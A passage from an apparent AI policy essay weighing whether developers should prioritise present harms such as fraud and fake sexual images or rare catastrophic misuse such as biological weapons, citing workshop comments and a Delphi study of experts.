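People are already losing money, receiving threats and finding fake sexual images of themselves. A government can identify many of these victims, try a measure and see whether it helps. After X blocked the Grok account from making bikini pictures, outsiders could see within days that it mostly worked. Nobody can test a defence against an unprecedented catastrophe in the same way, so companies could spend heavily on such defences without learning whether they work.

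Hypothetical harms may also always outrank current ones because the imagined numbers are so large. Even a tiny chance of a million deaths can outweigh thousands of actual crimes, though that chance may be little more than a guess. In Kelley and colleagues' workshops, one participant complained that companies were spending money and effort on AI that might exist in ten years while neglecting problems people had now. Another, who worked on extremism, admitted to making the same mistake.

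Work on present harms can prepare institutions for worse ones. A company that can't respond to abuse reports or recognise a banned user who returns is unlikely to catch someone patiently planning an attack. Work on worse harms less reliably helps with present ones, since a filter for questions about viruses doesn't help a schoolgirl whose classmates have made a fake nude of her.

### The case for putting catastrophic misuse first

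Societies usually learn to control a technology by correcting mistakes, which is possible only if they survive those mistakes largely intact. Banks can refund some fraud victims and change their procedures, but nobody can reverse a million deaths. The lack of past cases is therefore weak evidence of safety, and waiting for better evidence could be the most harmful choice.

Preventing catastrophic misuse also depends more on AI developers. Banks, police forces, schools and platforms can reduce present harms after a model has produced its output. But if a model gives someone the missing step in making a biological weapon, there may be few later chances to stop them. The developer's best chance to restrict that information is before release, especially with an open-weight model.

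The Delphi results offer some support for early action. The experts expected mitigation to cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points and from weapons and cyberattacks by about nine, among the largest reductions in the study. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with higher initial estimates had more room to fall. They also did not ask what any measure would cost or whether it would work.

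This argument is strongest for the few companies whose models might give attackers abilities they could not easily get elsewhere. It is much weaker for makers of image editors or voice cloners, whose products are unlikely to help with a biological weapon but may be used for abuse on the day they launch. Those companies should put consent checks and blocks on sexual images first. A company that sells both kinds of product needs staff for both kinds of work, because testing a model's answers about viruses and handling victims' requests to remove pictures require different people.
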